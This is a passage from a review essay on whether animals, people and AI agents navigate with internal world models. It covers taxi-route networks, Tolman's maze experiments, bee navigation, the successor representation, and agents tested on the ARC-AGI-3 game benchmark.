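| Shortest, with altered street lengths | 92% | 5% | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% |
| Random drives | 99% | 50% | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% |

Vafa and colleagues also tried to draw the street map that the networks' directions implied. Even for the network trained on random drives, the map included streets running in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist. Occasional slips can't explain this, because when the researchers added errors to correct routes at the same rate as the network made them, the reconstructed map was much closer to the real one.

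These results count against the idea that good performance proves a good model. A network can give the shortest route almost every time, and encode its current location in a form that a simple decoder can read, without having a consistent record of how the streets connect. The results also show that a more coherent model helps with rerouting. The networks trained only on efficient routes were lost after one or two unexpected turns, while the one trained on random drives could nearly always recover, even though its map failed the same-intersection test half the time.

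Random drives plausibly help because they cover streets and turns that an efficient driver never takes. Vafa and colleagues saw the same pattern in the board game Othello, where a network trained on artificially generated games handled imposed moves almost perfectly and one trained on championship games failed at once. All these networks learned by copying sequences, though. An agent that learns from reward makes its own wrong turns in training and has to recover from them, which may give it some of the experience that the shortest-route networks lacked. Wijmans and colleagues' blind agents had plenty of this experience, and their memories helped a second agent navigate in both directions, but nobody has tested them as strictly as the taxi-route networks.

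## Rats, mice, insects and people in mazes

Psychologists were arguing about what a rat learns in a maze decades before anyone trained a neural network. They tested rats by putting food where the animal had never found any, blocking its usual path, or opening a path it had never taken, then watching what it did. They had to rely on behavior because they couldn't copy one rat's memory into another, as Wijmans and colleagues did with their blind agents. A rat that has only learned to repeat rewarded turns should do badly after each change, while a rat with a map could work out a new route.

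### Learning before the first reward

In 1929, Hugh Blodgett ran three groups of rats through a maze with six junctions once a day. The first group found food at the end every time, the second only from the seventh day, and the third only from the third day. The second and third groups made more errors than the first until they found food, and then their errors dropped sharply.

Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik reported a larger version in 1930, with 14 junctions and 17 days of running. Macmillan's *Latent Learning*, a textbook illustration of their results, compares three groups. Rats that never found food improved only a little, while rats that always found food made steadily fewer errors. A third group ran without food for ten days and with food for the last seven, and its errors fell sharply on day 12, after a single reward. In the last week, this group seemed to make slightly fewer errors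 than the rats that always found food. Tolman and Honzik took two of the groups from one study and the third from another, so the comparison is a little less direct than it looks.

Tolman called this *latent learning*. Ormrod (2008) explains that, in Tolman's view, the third group must have learned as much as the always-fed group during the first ten days, and reward only made the rats use what they knew. The experiment rules out the simplest kind of model-free learner, because a basic Q-learner would have learned nothing in those ten days and very little from one reward.

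But Tolman's opponents had an answer that didn't involve a map. They held that a rat learns *habits*, which link a stimulus, such as the sight of a junction, to a response, such as turning right. For Clark Hull, the leading theorist of this school, reward strengthened the link. His follower Kenneth Spence dropped that assumption. According to UTEP's *Kenneth Spence*, a teaching page from the University of Texas at El Paso, Spence thought that habits form whenever a stimulus and a response occur together, and that reward changes only the incentive to act. In his theory, the strength of a response is roughly

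H × (D + K),

where H is the strength of the habit, D is a drive such as hunger, and K is the incentive. If the habits of turning right and left have strengths H₁ and H₂, the difference between the two responses is (H₁ − H₂)(D + K). Finding food raises K, which magnifies a preference that is already there.

The unfed rats could have acquired such a preference just by reaching the end. Every rat that finishes a run has taken the correct turn at each junction at least once and may never have taken the wrong one. Rats may also get tired of dead ends. In *The Effects of Blinds and Frequency in Latent Learning* (1957), Jensen concluded from three small studies that tiring of dead ends mattered more than how often a rat had made each turn. A rat that has learned to avoid dead ends knows something useful about the maze, but it needn't know where any corridor leads.

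Hull also tried to explain how a rat could seem to expect food. UTEP's *Clark Hull* describes his explanation, the anticipatory goal response. A rat that has eaten at the end of a maze starts to make faint eating movements earlier on the route, and the sensations from these movements become a stimulus for the correct turn. This avoids the word "expectation", but an internal signal that stands for food ahead and helps to select a turn is hard to tell apart from a prediction, so the two theories had become much closer than their supporters liked to admit.

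More recent work confirms that animals learn about a place before they need the knowledge. In *Innate heuristics and fast learning support escape route selection in mice* (2022), mice exploring a new arena learned which of several routes to a shelter was shortest before anything had threatened them. Afterwards they took the shortest route more often, but not always. The mice may have had a map, or they may have kept track of the shelter's direction and the walking distance to it.

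### Tolman's map and the sunburst maze

Tolman gathered his evidence in a 1948 article, "Cognitive maps in rats and men". *Goals and Habits in the Brain* recounts that his opponents compared the brain to a telephone switchboard that connects incoming signals to outgoing movements. Tolman thought that rats build something more like a map of the environment and use it to decide what to do. In *Re-Charting Tolman's Cognitive Maps*, Delmore (2025) disputes the common view that the article broke with behaviourism.

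Tolman distinguished broad maps from narrow "strip maps", which cover one route and help little when the animal starts from somewhere else. Goodman (2021), in *Place vs. Response Learning*, quotes Tolman's list of the conditions that produce strip maps: brain damage, too few landmarks, too much repetition of one path, and very strong motivation or frustration. Tolman's position is therefore more moderate than its reputation, but also harder to refute, since a rat that fails to take a shortcut may just have a strip map.

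Tolman's most famous evidence for broad maps came from the *sunburst maze*. He, Benbow Ritchie and Donald Kalish trained 56 rats to cross a round table and follow a winding path to food. They then blocked that path and added 18 straight paths fanning out from the table. One, path 6, led almost directly to where the food had been. Of the 53 rats that made a choice, 19 (36 per cent) took path 6, compared with the 8 per cent expected by chance. Tolman concluded that the rats knew where the food was and had inferred the shortcut.

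In *Tolman's Sunburst Maze 80 Years on*, Duvelle and Grieves (2026) reviewed every published version of the experiment they could find. They sorted 47 experiments from 13 studies, including the original, by the kind of path the animals or people chose most often above chance.

| Preferred path | Share of experiments |
|---|---|
| Next to the blocked training path | 32% |
| No preference | 26% |
| The shortcut | 17% |
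| A path with no special feature | 13% |
| One of the outermost paths | 6% |
| A path chosen because of a light or other visual cue | 6% |

The 17 per cent is a high estimate, because Duvelle and Grieves counted ties in favour of the shortcut. One of the positive results came from four blind rats. Another came from a maze in which the shortcut was also next to the training path, and a second experiment in the same maze didn't replicate the result.

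Tolman's group lit the room with a single lamp behind the food, and critics have long suspected that the rats simply walked towards it, which they could have done without knowing where anything was. But when other researchers moved the lamp, their rats didn't follow it. In a circular version of the maze, one path led straight to both the food and the light, and most rats chose paths next to the old route that led directly away from both. People in virtual versions did often follow the light, even when it took them away from the goal. Duvelle and Grieves find that none of the other oddities they consider in the original study, such as the strain of rat and the decision to ignore choices of the six leftmost paths, explains why its result was so different.

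An animal can also find a shortcut by *path integration*, which means keeping a running total of its own movements. If it walks 30 metres east and then 40 metres north, it can calculate that its starting point is 50 metres away to the south-west, without any record of what lies between. This could explain how blind rats found the shortcut, but it doesn't fit Tolman's rats very well. Small errors in the running total should send some animals down the paths on either side of path 6, but his rats chose those paths less often than chance.

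The failures don't show that rats lack maps, though. A fair test of a shortcut requires a path the animal has never taken, but a table that suddenly has 18 new paths may make a rat explore or panic instead of looking for food. Even Tolman's rats took three and a half minutes on average to decide. A rat with a map might also try to rejoin the familiar route beyond the block. Duvelle and Grieves checked for this and found that the animals did not prefer the neighbouring path that was more likely to meet the old route. It seems likelier that the animals were repeating the direction in which they used to leave the table.

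Some subjects knew more than their choices showed. In one virtual version, people in all three groups pointed to the goal about equally well, although one group took the shortcut more often than the others. People also drew reasonably accurate plans of the maze whether or not they had taken the shortcut. In a study of four rats, researchers recorded cells that signal which way the head is facing. The directions these cells signaled stayed within one degree on average when the maze changed, yet the rats chose the shortcut first in only one of 16 tests. Evidently, an accurate sense of direction wasn't enough, or the rats weren't using it to choose a path.

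Detours around obstacles are a less demanding test. Duvelle and Grieves note that animals overwhelmingly stay close to an obstacle and follow its edge until they find a familiar path or can approach the goal directly. Wall-following algorithms do much the same. *Early Failures Benefit Subsequent Task Performance* (2016) describes 14 mice in a maze with several correct routes, some of which the experimenters later blocked. All the mice found workable detours, but they settled on different ones and stuck to them. The mice that explored most at the beginning did best later, which suggests that early exploration gave them knowledge they could use when the route changed.

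### Do bees have maps?

Biologists have had the same argument about insects. James Gould reported in 1986 that honeybees took new shortcuts between two feeding sites. Duvelle and Grieves recount that several groups failed to repeat this unless prominent landmarks at one site were visible from the other. In that case, the bees could have flown towards something they recognised.

"No need for a cognitive map", a 2011 paper by Holk Cruse and Rüdiger Wehner, describes a simulated insect that combines path integration with separate memories of landmarks. Suppose the insect has learned that one feeding site is 300 metres east of the nest and another is 400 metres north. At the first site, its running total is 300 metres east. If it now wants food from the second site, it heads for the place where the total would be 400 metres north, which takes it 500 metres north-west along a line it has never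 travelled. It finds this shortcut by subtracting its current total from the remembered one, without any record of how places connect.

Cruse and Wehner reject the objection that two sets of coordinates on a common grid are already a simple map, because the insect can use them only in limited ways. In their network, only the system that controls path integration has access to the insect's position, and the landmark memories can't be combined with that position or with one another to plan a route. The insect therefore behaves as if it had a map in some situations, but it can't work out the other things it could with a map.

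Path integration fails if someone carries the insect to a new place in a dark box, because the running total doesn't include the trip. James Cheeseman, Randolf Menzel and colleagues used this failure in 2014, when they anaesthetised bees to delay their internal clocks and released them away from the hive. Bees find compass directions from the sun and the time of day, so these bees flew the wrong way at first, but they then corrected their course and got home about as well as bees with accurate clocks. The researchers concluded that bees have a cognitive map.

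Allen Cheung and other insect researchers replied in the same year that this evidence was still not convincing. A bee that knows how the skyline looks from around its hive can turn and move so that its view becomes more familiar, and this may lead it home without a compass or a map. Cheeseman and his co-authors answered that a map remained the best explanation. A decisive test would need a goal that bees can't reach by matching familiar views or by subtracting vectors, which is hard to arrange for an animal that flies over open fields and sees the whole horizon.

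### Going to a place or repeating a turn

In 1946, Tolman's group also directly compared learning a map with learning a habit. Their maze was shaped like a plus sign, and a rat could start from the north or south arm and find food in the east or west arm. In the *place task*, the food stayed in one arm, so the correct turn depended on where the rat had started. In the *response task*, the experimenters moved the food so that the same turn was always correct. The rats learned the place task much faster, and Tolman concluded that learning places was the more basic ability.

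Blodgett and a colleague soon found the opposite. They trained rats with one starting arm and one food location, so that either strategy would work, then changed the test to see which one the rats had used. Most rats repeated the turn. Goodman explains that the dispute ended with the finding that rats tend to learn places when the maze is surrounded by many different objects and turns when the surroundings are plain. Stress makes them rely more on turns. Rats learn places quickly when training runs follow each other within half a minute and slowly when runs are 15 to 30 minutes apart, while the opposite holds for turns.

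In 1996, Mark Packard and James McGaugh showed that the amount of training also matters, and that different parts of the brain support the two strategies. They trained rats to find food by running from one arm of a plus-shaped maze to another, then tested them from the opposite starting arm on the eighth and sixteenth days. A rat that went to the arm where it usually found food was relying on place, and one that made its usual turn was relying on habit. Before each test, the researchers injected either salt water or lidocaine, an anaesthetic that briefly silences nearby cells. The injection went into the hippocampus, which is important for spatial memory, or the caudate nucleus, part of the striatum, a region involved in habits.

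| Treatment before the test | Day 8 | Day 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Salt water | Most went to the place | Most repeated the turn |
| Hippocampus silenced | No preference | Most repeated the turn |
| Caudate nucleus silenced | Most went to the place | Most went to the place |

The bottom right cell is the most interesting. After two weeks, untreated rats behaved as if they knew only which way to turn, but with the caudate nucleus silenced, they went to the correct place. The rats therefore still knew the place even when they were acting on habit. An observer who saw only the untreated rats on day 16 would wrongly have concluded that they lacked this knowledge. Still, a rat doesn't need a full map to find a familiar place, since it could do so by approaching a particular set of objects in the room.

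Habits can be very rigid. Maier (1935) describes rats that ran straight into the end walls after experimenters shortened the alleys of a familiar maze. Honzik (1933) swapped some parts of a maze that rats had been learning for 11 days, and their errors rose sharply. He couldn't say whether they had lost the cues that told them where to turn or were distracted by the change. A shift to habit makes sense in a maze that stays the same, because the rat no longer has to work out where it is before choosing. The agents that Wijmans and colleagues trained in a single house likewise came to rely on fixed routes.

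### Fast learning in a labyrinth

Most laboratory tasks give an animal only one choice at a time. *Mice in a labyrinth show rapid learning, sudden insight, and efficient exploration* (Rosenberg, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) describes a maze that forks six times between the entrance and each of its 64 dead ends, one of which offered water to thirsty mice. The mice could enter and leave freely, and they made about 2,000 decisions an hour.

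After about ten rewards, the mice could run the correct route to the water. The researchers describe this as a ten-bit choice, equivalent to picking the right option out of about a thousand. They estimate that the mice learned a thousand times faster than mice do in typical laboratory tasks with two options. Many mice also improved abruptly from one minute to the next, and the researchers suggest that they had a sudden insight into the maze's structure.

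The mice covered new ground efficiently, and Rosenberg and colleagues found that local turning rules explain most of that efficiency. For example, a mouse tends to go forward instead of turning back, and to alternate between left and right. Following these rules doesn't require it to remember which parts of the labyrinth it has visited. The animals therefore searched much as the simple maze algorithms do, and remembered what mattered once they had found it. Their memory of the route to the water may be only a list of six turns, so their fast learning doesn't by itself prove that they had a map.

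Zheng, Guimarães and colleagues make a stronger case for an internal world model in a September 2026 preprint, *Rapid spatial cognition in mice, with and without neocortex and hippocampus*. They tested mice in a three-dimensional labyrinth that could be rearranged. Within a few hours, the mice solved a complex route, applied what they had learned to similar problems, and came to favour a correct decision far removed from the reward. Computational modelling suggested that they had learned much of this before their first reward, by building a model of the labyrinth. This is latent learning again, in a task closer to a game with sparse rewards. The inference still depends on which computational model best fits the behaviour, so a new model could change it.

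Zheng and colleagues also tested mutant mice that had no neocortex or hippocampus. These mice showed all the same abilities and remembered the task for weeks, though they learned later than ordinary mice, mainly because they explored less efficiently. This is surprising after Packard and McGaugh's experiment, in which silencing the hippocampus removed the preference for the right place. But Packard and McGaugh silenced the hippocampus in normal adult brains, whereas the mutants had developed without one. Zheng and colleagues argue that a few hours are too short for the rest of the brain to reorganise for the task, but it could still have reorganised more generally as the mice grew up.

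Researchers can also design mazes in which simple strategies fail, such as always taking the corridor that points most nearly towards the goal. *Flexible route planning and rapid structure learning by mice in complex environments* (2026) describes eight mice that learned four layouts in turn on a six-by-six grid. The researchers optimised one layout so that a mouse following the direction of the goal would behave very differently from one that knew the structure of the maze. With practice, the mice took fewer unnecessary steps in every layout, and they improved most in this one. A fixed preference for the direction of the goal can't explain that improvement, so the mice must have learned something about the corridors. However, they could have made some of the same gains by learning the best turn at each junction for each goal.

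### Between a habit and a full model

The *successor representation* offers a way to explain latent learning without assuming that the animal plans with a full map. Peter Dayan introduced it in 1993. For each pair of places s and s′, the learner stores how often it expects to be in s′ in the future if it starts in s, counting later visits for less:

M(s, s′) = expected sum over t of γᵗ × [1 if the learner is in s′ after t steps, otherwise 0].

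Here γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how far ahead the learner looks. *Learning predictive cognitive maps with spiking neurons during behavior and replays* describes M as a table with a row and a column for every place, in which an entry is larger when the animal is more likely to reach that place and will get there sooner. The value of a place is then

V(s) = Σₛ′ M(s, s′) R(s′),

where R(s′) is the reward in s′.

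Suppose a rat repeatedly walks from room A through room B to room C, where each trip ends. If γ is 0.9, the row for A contains 1 for A itself, 0.9 for B and 0.81 for C. The rat can learn these numbers with no food in the maze, by comparing each prediction with where it goes next. When food appears in C, the rat can multiply the food's value by 0.81 to get the value of starting in A, without any new walks. If the food moves to B, the rat multiplies by 0.9 instead. A rat that stores only the values of its actions would have to relearn them all.

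The successor representation copes less well when the layout changes. If someone closes the door between B and C, the entry for getting from A to C stays at 0.81 until the rat discovers the block and corrects the entries for B and then A. A rat with a full model could delete the one connection and plan again. The entries also depend on the rat's habits. Suppose room X has two exits and the rat takes the right one only one time in ten. If one unit of food appears behind the right exit, the rat values X at 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, although it could get 0.9 by always going right. It would prefer another room, valued at 0.18, that leads to only a fifth as much food.

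*Spatial Representations in the Human Brain* places this kind of learning between model-free and model-based learning, and describes it as less demanding than storing a complete map. It does take less effort to make a decision this way, but it can take more memory. In a maze with 1,000 junctions and three corridors at each, a list of neighbours has 3,000 entries, while a complete table of future visits has a million. The table counts as a world model in the sense used here because it predicts where the learner will end up, not only which turn to take, though its predictions assume that the learner carries on as usual.

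*Predictive maps in rats and humans for spatial navigation* (De Cothi, Nyberg and colleagues, 2022) compared this idea with its rivals by giving rats, people and learning algorithms the same mazes. The rats moved around a grid of removable sections, and the people explored a virtual copy. Both had to reach a hidden goal while the researchers kept changing the barriers, which opened shortcuts and forced detours. One algorithm was model-free, one used a successor representation, and one had a full model and searched it for the best route.

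Rats and people took very similar paths, and both most closely resembled the paths produced by the successor representation. People's paths also had some features of the algorithm that planned with a full model. This is better evidence than the sunburst maze, because the animals made many choices and each algorithm made detailed predictions about them. The experiment is also a hard test for the successor representation, which is weakest when barriers move. Mammals seem to handle such changes better than pure habit would allow, but less well than a planner with a correct map. But a good match shows only that an algorithm behaves like the animal, and de Cothi and colleagues compared three of many possible kinds of algorithm.

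The same caution applies to a 2026 study of marmosets (small monkeys) foraging freely among several food dispensers. *Experience-dependent emergence of multi-scale spatial organization during foraging in freely moving marmosets* found that an animal's current location predicted its visits over several later steps, even though the full order of visits varied. The researchers calculated successor representations from the animals' movements and found that γ = 0.7 gave the best predictions, so a visit three steps away counts for about a third as much as the present one. This shows that successor representations describe the monkeys' routes well, but not whether the monkeys store anything like them.

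### People in an impossible maze

Even people who have learned a maze well may not have a mental map that could be drawn on paper. William Warren and colleagues tested this in 2017 with a virtual maze that people explored on foot, wearing headsets. The maze contained two "wormholes" that invisibly moved anyone who walked through them to another part of the maze, several metres away, and turned them 90 degrees. No flat map could show the whole layout correctly, because the same walk could lead to two different positions.

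People learned to find objects in this maze and used the wormholes as part of their routes, generally without noticing anything wrong. When asked to walk straight from one object to another, they set off in directions that made sense if the wormhole were an ordinary corridor. Together, these directions implied a space with tears and folds. They had not run into the contradictions that should arise from fitting everything onto a single consistent map.

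Warren and colleagues concluded that people store a *cognitive graph*. It records which places connect, with rough distances and angles for each connection, but doesn't put every place on one common grid. Such a graph still counts as a map. It resembles the street plan with impossible flyovers that Vafa and colleagues recovered from their taxi-route networks. The maze, however, really did contain the impossible connections, and people who remembered them could find their way.

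## Agents placed in unfamiliar games without instructions

*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) presents a collection of video games that the foundation's own studio designed to be unlike any existing ones. The player sees a 64 by 64 grid of coloured cells. Depending on the game, it can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody tells it what the keys do or how to win, whereas William Warren's volunteers, who had never walked through his maze before, knew which objects they had to find. The player's only sign of progress is reaching the next level.

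Every game has at least six levels. The first is easy, and later levels combine new rules with ones the player has already met. The Foundation tested each game on ten members of the public and kept it only if at least two of them finished all its levels on the first attempt. It published 25 games and keeps another 110 private for testing.

An agent's score depends on how many actions it takes. If a typical successful person needs h actions for a level and the agent needs a, the agent earns

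min(1.15, h/a)²

for that level. An agent that takes twice as many actions as the person earns 25 per cent, and one that takes ten times as many earns 1 per cent. Official tests stop an agent after five times the human count, so a level it finishes at the last moment is worth 4 per cent. Later levels carry more weight, and thinking or running code between actions costs nothing. The scores therefore bear mainly on whether an agent needs a model to succeed efficiently. An agent that could win every level by patient searching would still score close to zero.

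The Foundation also chose its levels so that luck rarely helps. Random play could succeed at most once in 10,000 attempts, with exceptions for opening levels. For example, random play wins the first level of the game ls20 once in 355 attempts. The Foundation wants the games to test four abilities, including modelling, which is the ability to turn observations into something that predicts future states. However, an agent might still win without modelling.

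### How much the games hide

An unfamiliar game needn't have hidden state, since a player can see the whole board without knowing that one coloured square rotates whatever touches it. But some levels do have it. *Memento 3* (2026) describes a fog in the last level of ls20 that covers everything outside the player's surroundings. In *OPINE-World*, Courtis, Li and Sanner (2026) chose the game g50t for closer study partly because the effect of a move depends on earlier moves. The Foundation's paper gives no count of such levels. Most researchers publish averages over whole games or sets of games, which don't show how well agents handle hidden state.

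A milder kind of hidden state is a counter that the screen shows only roughly. Lehmann, Aioanei and Vahdati (2026), in *Tycho*, analyse a game called tu93, in which a bar of 64 cells shrinks as the player uses up its moves. If the level allows M moves in all, the bar has

round(64(M − n)/M)

lit cells after n moves. A player who sees it drop from 64 to 63 after the first move knows only that M is somewhere from 43 to 127. If the next move takes the bar to 61, M must be between 43 and 51. This is a simple belief update, in which the player crosses out impossible values instead of adjusting probabilities. But a player that can reach the goal in 20 moves has no need to work it out.

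Lehmann and colleagues also prove a lower bound on what an agent must remember to predict correctly. Suppose two histories end on the same screen, but some sequence of moves would have different results after each. An agent that predicts those results correctly must distinguish the two histories in its memory. For instance, an agent in a long, featureless corridor has the same view six steps from the door as it does ten steps away, but six more steps reach the door only from the nearer point. The bound doesn't apply to an agent that only has to reach the door, because walking on is right in both cases. Predicting can therefore take more memory than acting well, as with the hidden masses in Li and Xu's robot task.

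### A record of every screen

Systematic searching solves some of these levels. *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (Rudakov, Shock and Cowley, 2025) describes an agent built for an early preview of the benchmark, which had six games and 52 levels and allowed up to 96,000 actions per game.

The agent divides each screen into patches of a single colour, ignores anything that looks like a status bar, and turns the rest into a code that identifies the screen. For every screen, it records which actions it has tried and which screen each one led to. It takes an untried action if the current screen has one, and otherwise follows the shortest recorded route to a screen that does. In games with clicks, it first tries the patches that look most like buttons. It has no network to train and does not infer general rules about how the game works.

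In full-length runs, the explorer solved a median of 30 levels. It finished the first level of ls20 in about 124 actions and the second in about 3,200, but it never solved the third, which has too many possible screens. If a person needed 50 actions for a level and the explorer needed 3,200, the explorer would score 0.02 per cent under the present scoring. An official test would have stopped it after 250 actions.

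Rudakov and colleagues also compared agents limited to 4,000 actions per game. On the three private games, the explorer solved 10 levels, random play solved 6, and an agent that used the language model GPT-4.1 to write code solved 5. The GPT-4.1 agent was run only once, so its losing to random play by one level means little. It is more informative that the agent did not clearly beat random play, though newer language models have long since done better.

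The explorer's record is a world model by the definition used here, though under another description the explorer could count as an agent without a model. With the record, the agent can predict the result of any action it has already tried on a given screen, and it uses the record to plan routes. The record is also a map of the game's screens because, unlike Trémaux's marks on the floor, it stores where each exit leads. The explorer's 30 levels therefore show how far an agent can get with a very simple model, without being able to predict the results of untried actions.

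A simpler version of the explorer gives some idea of how much the recorded routes help. It prefers untried actions on the current screen but can't plan its way back to other screens. It solved four levels of one private game within 4,000 actions, while the full version solved seven.

The winner of the preview contest used a model that was even simpler in one respect, because it predicted only whether an action would change the screen, not how. According to the Foundation, the winner trained a network to make these predictions and then favoured the actions predicted to cause a change. The network's predictions could apply to screens it had never seen.

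Rudakov and colleagues write that their explorer would fail in games with hidden state or chance. It assumes that each screen stands for a single state. The explorer never got far enough in ls20 to reach the fog at the end, but two places there could look alike, and it would record them as one. A route learned from one place might then lead somewhere else from the other. The explorer could avoid this by labelling each screen with the moves that led to it, but then it would rarely recognise a place it had visited before, and its record would grow with every step.

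### Writing the rules as a program

Unlike the explorer, a program can use what happened on one screen to predict what will happen on another, because a rule such as "keys change colour on this pad" applies to every key the program recognises. Rodionov (2026), in *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents*, had language models write such programs while they played.

Rodionov's agent writes Python functions that reconstruct the state of the game, predict the effect of each action and recognise a finished level. A checking program replays every recorded move and reports any the functions get wrong. Once the functions reproduce every recorded move, the agent uses them to search for a sequence of actions that should win. It then tries the sequence in the real game, stopping as soon as the screen differs from the prediction. Between attempts, a controller prompts the agent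 to simplify its program, because a short program that fits the recorded moves is more likely to capture the real rules than a long list of special cases.

The agent finished 15 of the 25 public games with GPT-5.5 as its language model, and its mean score was 58.12 per cent. With the older GPT-5.4, it finished 8 and averaged 41.29 per cent. Rodionov discarded earlier runs in which agents could obtain outside information.

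The results varied widely. GPT-5.5 solved no levels in one game after nearly 1,600 actions, although GPT-5.4 had solved four. Rodionov suspects that an agent sometimes commits to a wrong program too early and then keeps refining it instead of considering alternatives. He didn't publish a comparison with an agent without a program. His preliminary experiments suggested that simpler agents might do about as well, but those experiments used the setup whose results he had discarded.

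Courtis and colleagues' system, OPINE-World, deals with early commitment by keeping track of what the agent doesn't yet understand. For each combination of object type, action and visible context, it counts how often each effect has occurred. If there are m possible effects, it estimates the probability of an effect e as

(1 + number of times e occurred) / (m + number of trials).

It then calculates the entropy of these estimates, scaled so that 1 means complete uncertainty. Suppose pushing a red block either moves it or leaves it in place. If the block has moved in all six pushes so far, the estimates are 7/8 and 1/8, and the entropy is 0.54. If it has moved in three of the six, both estimates are 1/2 and the entropy is 1.

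The games involve no chance, so if a push sometimes works and sometimes fails, the agent has overlooked something that decides the outcome. It might be an earlier move, a switch in another part of the level, or a detail in plain view. The system searches for a fact that separates the successful pushes from the failed ones, and it directs the agent to test the cases whose results are least certain. The agent can discover hidden state this way, as long as it can recover the missing fact from what it has already seen.

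OPINE-World scored 78.40 per cent with Claude Opus 4.8 and finished 20 of the 25 public games. Without the uncertainty estimates, it scored 58.2 per cent and finished 12. In several games, that version repeated familiar moves and never tested the one interaction that the solution required. Both versions wrote a program and planned with it, so the 20-point difference measures the value of good experiments rather than of a model. Claude Opus 4.8 alone scored 1.5 per cent, but it also lacked the rest of the system, including the stored record of past moves.

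In a smaller study, *Explore Before You Solve* (Liew, 2026), a very small language model apparently solved 4 of the 25 games when it explored first. Without exploring, it solved none of a set of five games, but it couldn't act at all in that version because its planner required a hypothesis that only exploration could supply. Lehmann and colleagues also point out that Liew's software records a lost game as solved, so the study is weak evidence.

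### Taking the program away

*Schema* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports the most informative ablations. Its system resembles Rodionov's but leaves more decisions to the language model, such as when to experiment and how to search for a plan. With Claude Fable 5, the system scored 99.2 per cent on the public games. The same model scored 58.7 per cent in Claude Code, an ordinary programming tool in which it could also keep notes and run code.

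Zeng and colleagues then removed or replaced one part of the system at a time. They ran these tests with Claude Opus 4.8, a weaker model, on the ten games that take people the most actions.

| Version of the system | Mean score |
|---|---|
| Complete | 72.9% |
| No tool for checking the program against past moves | 62.3% |
| No tool for searching the program for a plan | 59.2% |
| Rules written as prose instead of a program | 58.8% |
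| Plans continue after a wrong prediction | 52.4% |

Replacing the program with prose lowered the score by 14 points. In one level, the agent had to fit together pieces with connectors, one of which kept growing. The agent with a program could list the possible arrangements and test them against the rules, and it finished in 279 actions. The agent with prose kept going back over how the connectors worked and took 1,219 actions.

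However, prose can also be a world model. If an agent's notes correctly describe what each key does, the agent can use them to predict what pressing a key will do. The experiment therefore compares two ways of writing down a model. It shows that a model is more useful when the agent can run and test it, but it doesn't show how an agent would do without a model.

The version that ignored wrong predictions scored six points lower than the one with prose. In the game ls20, it assumed it could use refuelling stations more than once. After a station failed to behave as predicted, it carried out 42 more actions of the same plan, returned to an empty station and ran out of energy. Scores vary from run to run, so the difference may be partly chance, but the example shows how a model can do harm if the agent keeps trusting it after a prediction fails.

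Lehmann and colleagues came closer to testing an agent without a world model. They ran four versions of their system, Tycho, once each on all 25 public games, using Claude Opus 4.8. The first had no program and reasoned directly from the record of play. The second could write its own program, the third could ask a specialised helper to write one, and in the fourth the software called the helper automatically whenever a prediction failed.

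The version that could ask for help scored highest, at 88.49 per cent, ahead of the one without a program. The version with automatic repair produced programs that reproduced past moves much more accurately, but it scored only 83.07 per cent. These two versions were run only once each, so their order could easily change, but it still seems clear that greater accuracy didn't bring a large gain. An agent that has misunderstood the goal gains little from predicting accurately how pieces move, and much of what a program predicts may not affect the next decision.

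Even the version without a program had a complete record of its moves, notes that lasted from level to level, and the ability to search the record with code. These may account for much of its performance. Lehmann and colleagues describe another system, PRO-LONG, that supplies little else. It saves every screen, action and result in one log that a coding agent can search, and it doesn't require a world model. With Claude Fable 5, it scored 94.6 per cent in a single pass through the public games.

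Claude Fable 5 scored 58.7 per cent in Claude Code, so the log seems to account for about 36 points, and Schema's other tools for about 5 more. The tests weren't identical, so the comparison is rough. It suggests a strong language model benefits greatly from a reliable memory of what has happened, even when nobody asks it to write down the rules. But PRO-LONG's agents sometimes wrote programs to predict the effects of their moves anyway. That is some evidence that capable agents tend to build models, and it means PRO-LONG's score doesn't clearly show that agents can succeed without a model.

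Rodionov later compared textual reasoning with several ways of writing programs, and Lehmann and colleagues summarise his results. The version with the strictest checks came first in all four of his comparisons, although it used the most computing. Requiring the agent to maintain a program didn't always help. Together with the results from Schema and Tycho, this suggests that writing down a model is not enough, and that the benefit comes from testing it and using it at the right moments.

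The strongest evidence for the efficiency claim may be how few actions the best agents took. With Claude Opus 5, Tycho completed all 183 public levels in 6,641 actions, 61 per cent fewer than the human baseline. That is about 36 actions per level, including any used to explore. An agent would need extraordinary luck to do this by trial and error alone, so Tycho must have been able to judge many actions before trying them. Some of that ability could have come from general knowledge of games that the language model acquired in training, and some from rules it worked out during play.

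All these systems, however, played the public games, which the Foundation never counts in its official ranking. The public games are easier than the private ones, and developers can study them while designing their agents. Recordings of successful play also circulate. In one of the Foundation's comparisons, a specialised *harness* (the software that supplies a language model with tools and memory) raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0 to 97.1 per cent on one game but left it at 0 on another.

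### One language model with two kinds of memory

The ARC Prize Foundation's official tests use private games and harnesses that aren't tailored to them. When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, the best language model scored 0.50 per cent. In September, the Foundation reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that Astra, a much newer model, scored 62.7 per cent with the Standard harness, which treats all companies' models alike. It scored 99.9 per cent with a harness that uses OpenAI's own features for managing *context*, the material a language model can read when it chooses its next action.

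Both results come from the same model, so the 37-point difference can't be due to what Astra learned in training. The most likely explanation is memory. Each screen has 4,096 cells, and the Foundation notes that keeping all recent screens soon fills a language model's context window. Some screens then have to be shortened or dropped. If a harness drops the screen on which the player learned what a key does, the player has to test the key again, and each repeated test lowers the score.

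Astra seems to have had enough general knowledge for almost every game, but it needed a better record of the current one. Similarly, the agents' performance in Memory Maze depended heavily on how they stored what they had seen. It is hard to draw a firmer conclusion because OpenAI's features may preserve old screens, conclusions that Astra has already drawn, or both. An agent that keeps its conclusions about the rules has something close to a world model.

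The scores also don't show what happens inside the network. Astra may predict the result of each action and compare the predictions, or it may recognise situations that resemble ones from its training and respond with a move that usually works. It may also do both. Decoders and interventions, such as those Bush and colleagues used on a Sokoban player, could help distinguish these possibilities, but they require access to the network's activity.

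Behavioural tests would need only Astra's moves. A researcher could wait until Astra had solved a level, then change the goal but keep the same rules and layout. An agent with a good world model should need few extra actions to reach the new goal. Forced detours, like those Vafa and colleagues imposed on the networks they trained on taxi routes, would test whether the agent could recover from a position it hadn't planned to be in. Ordinary ARC-AGI-3 scores can't replace these tests, although the later levels do reward players for reusing rules in new layouts.

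### A world of 256 rooms

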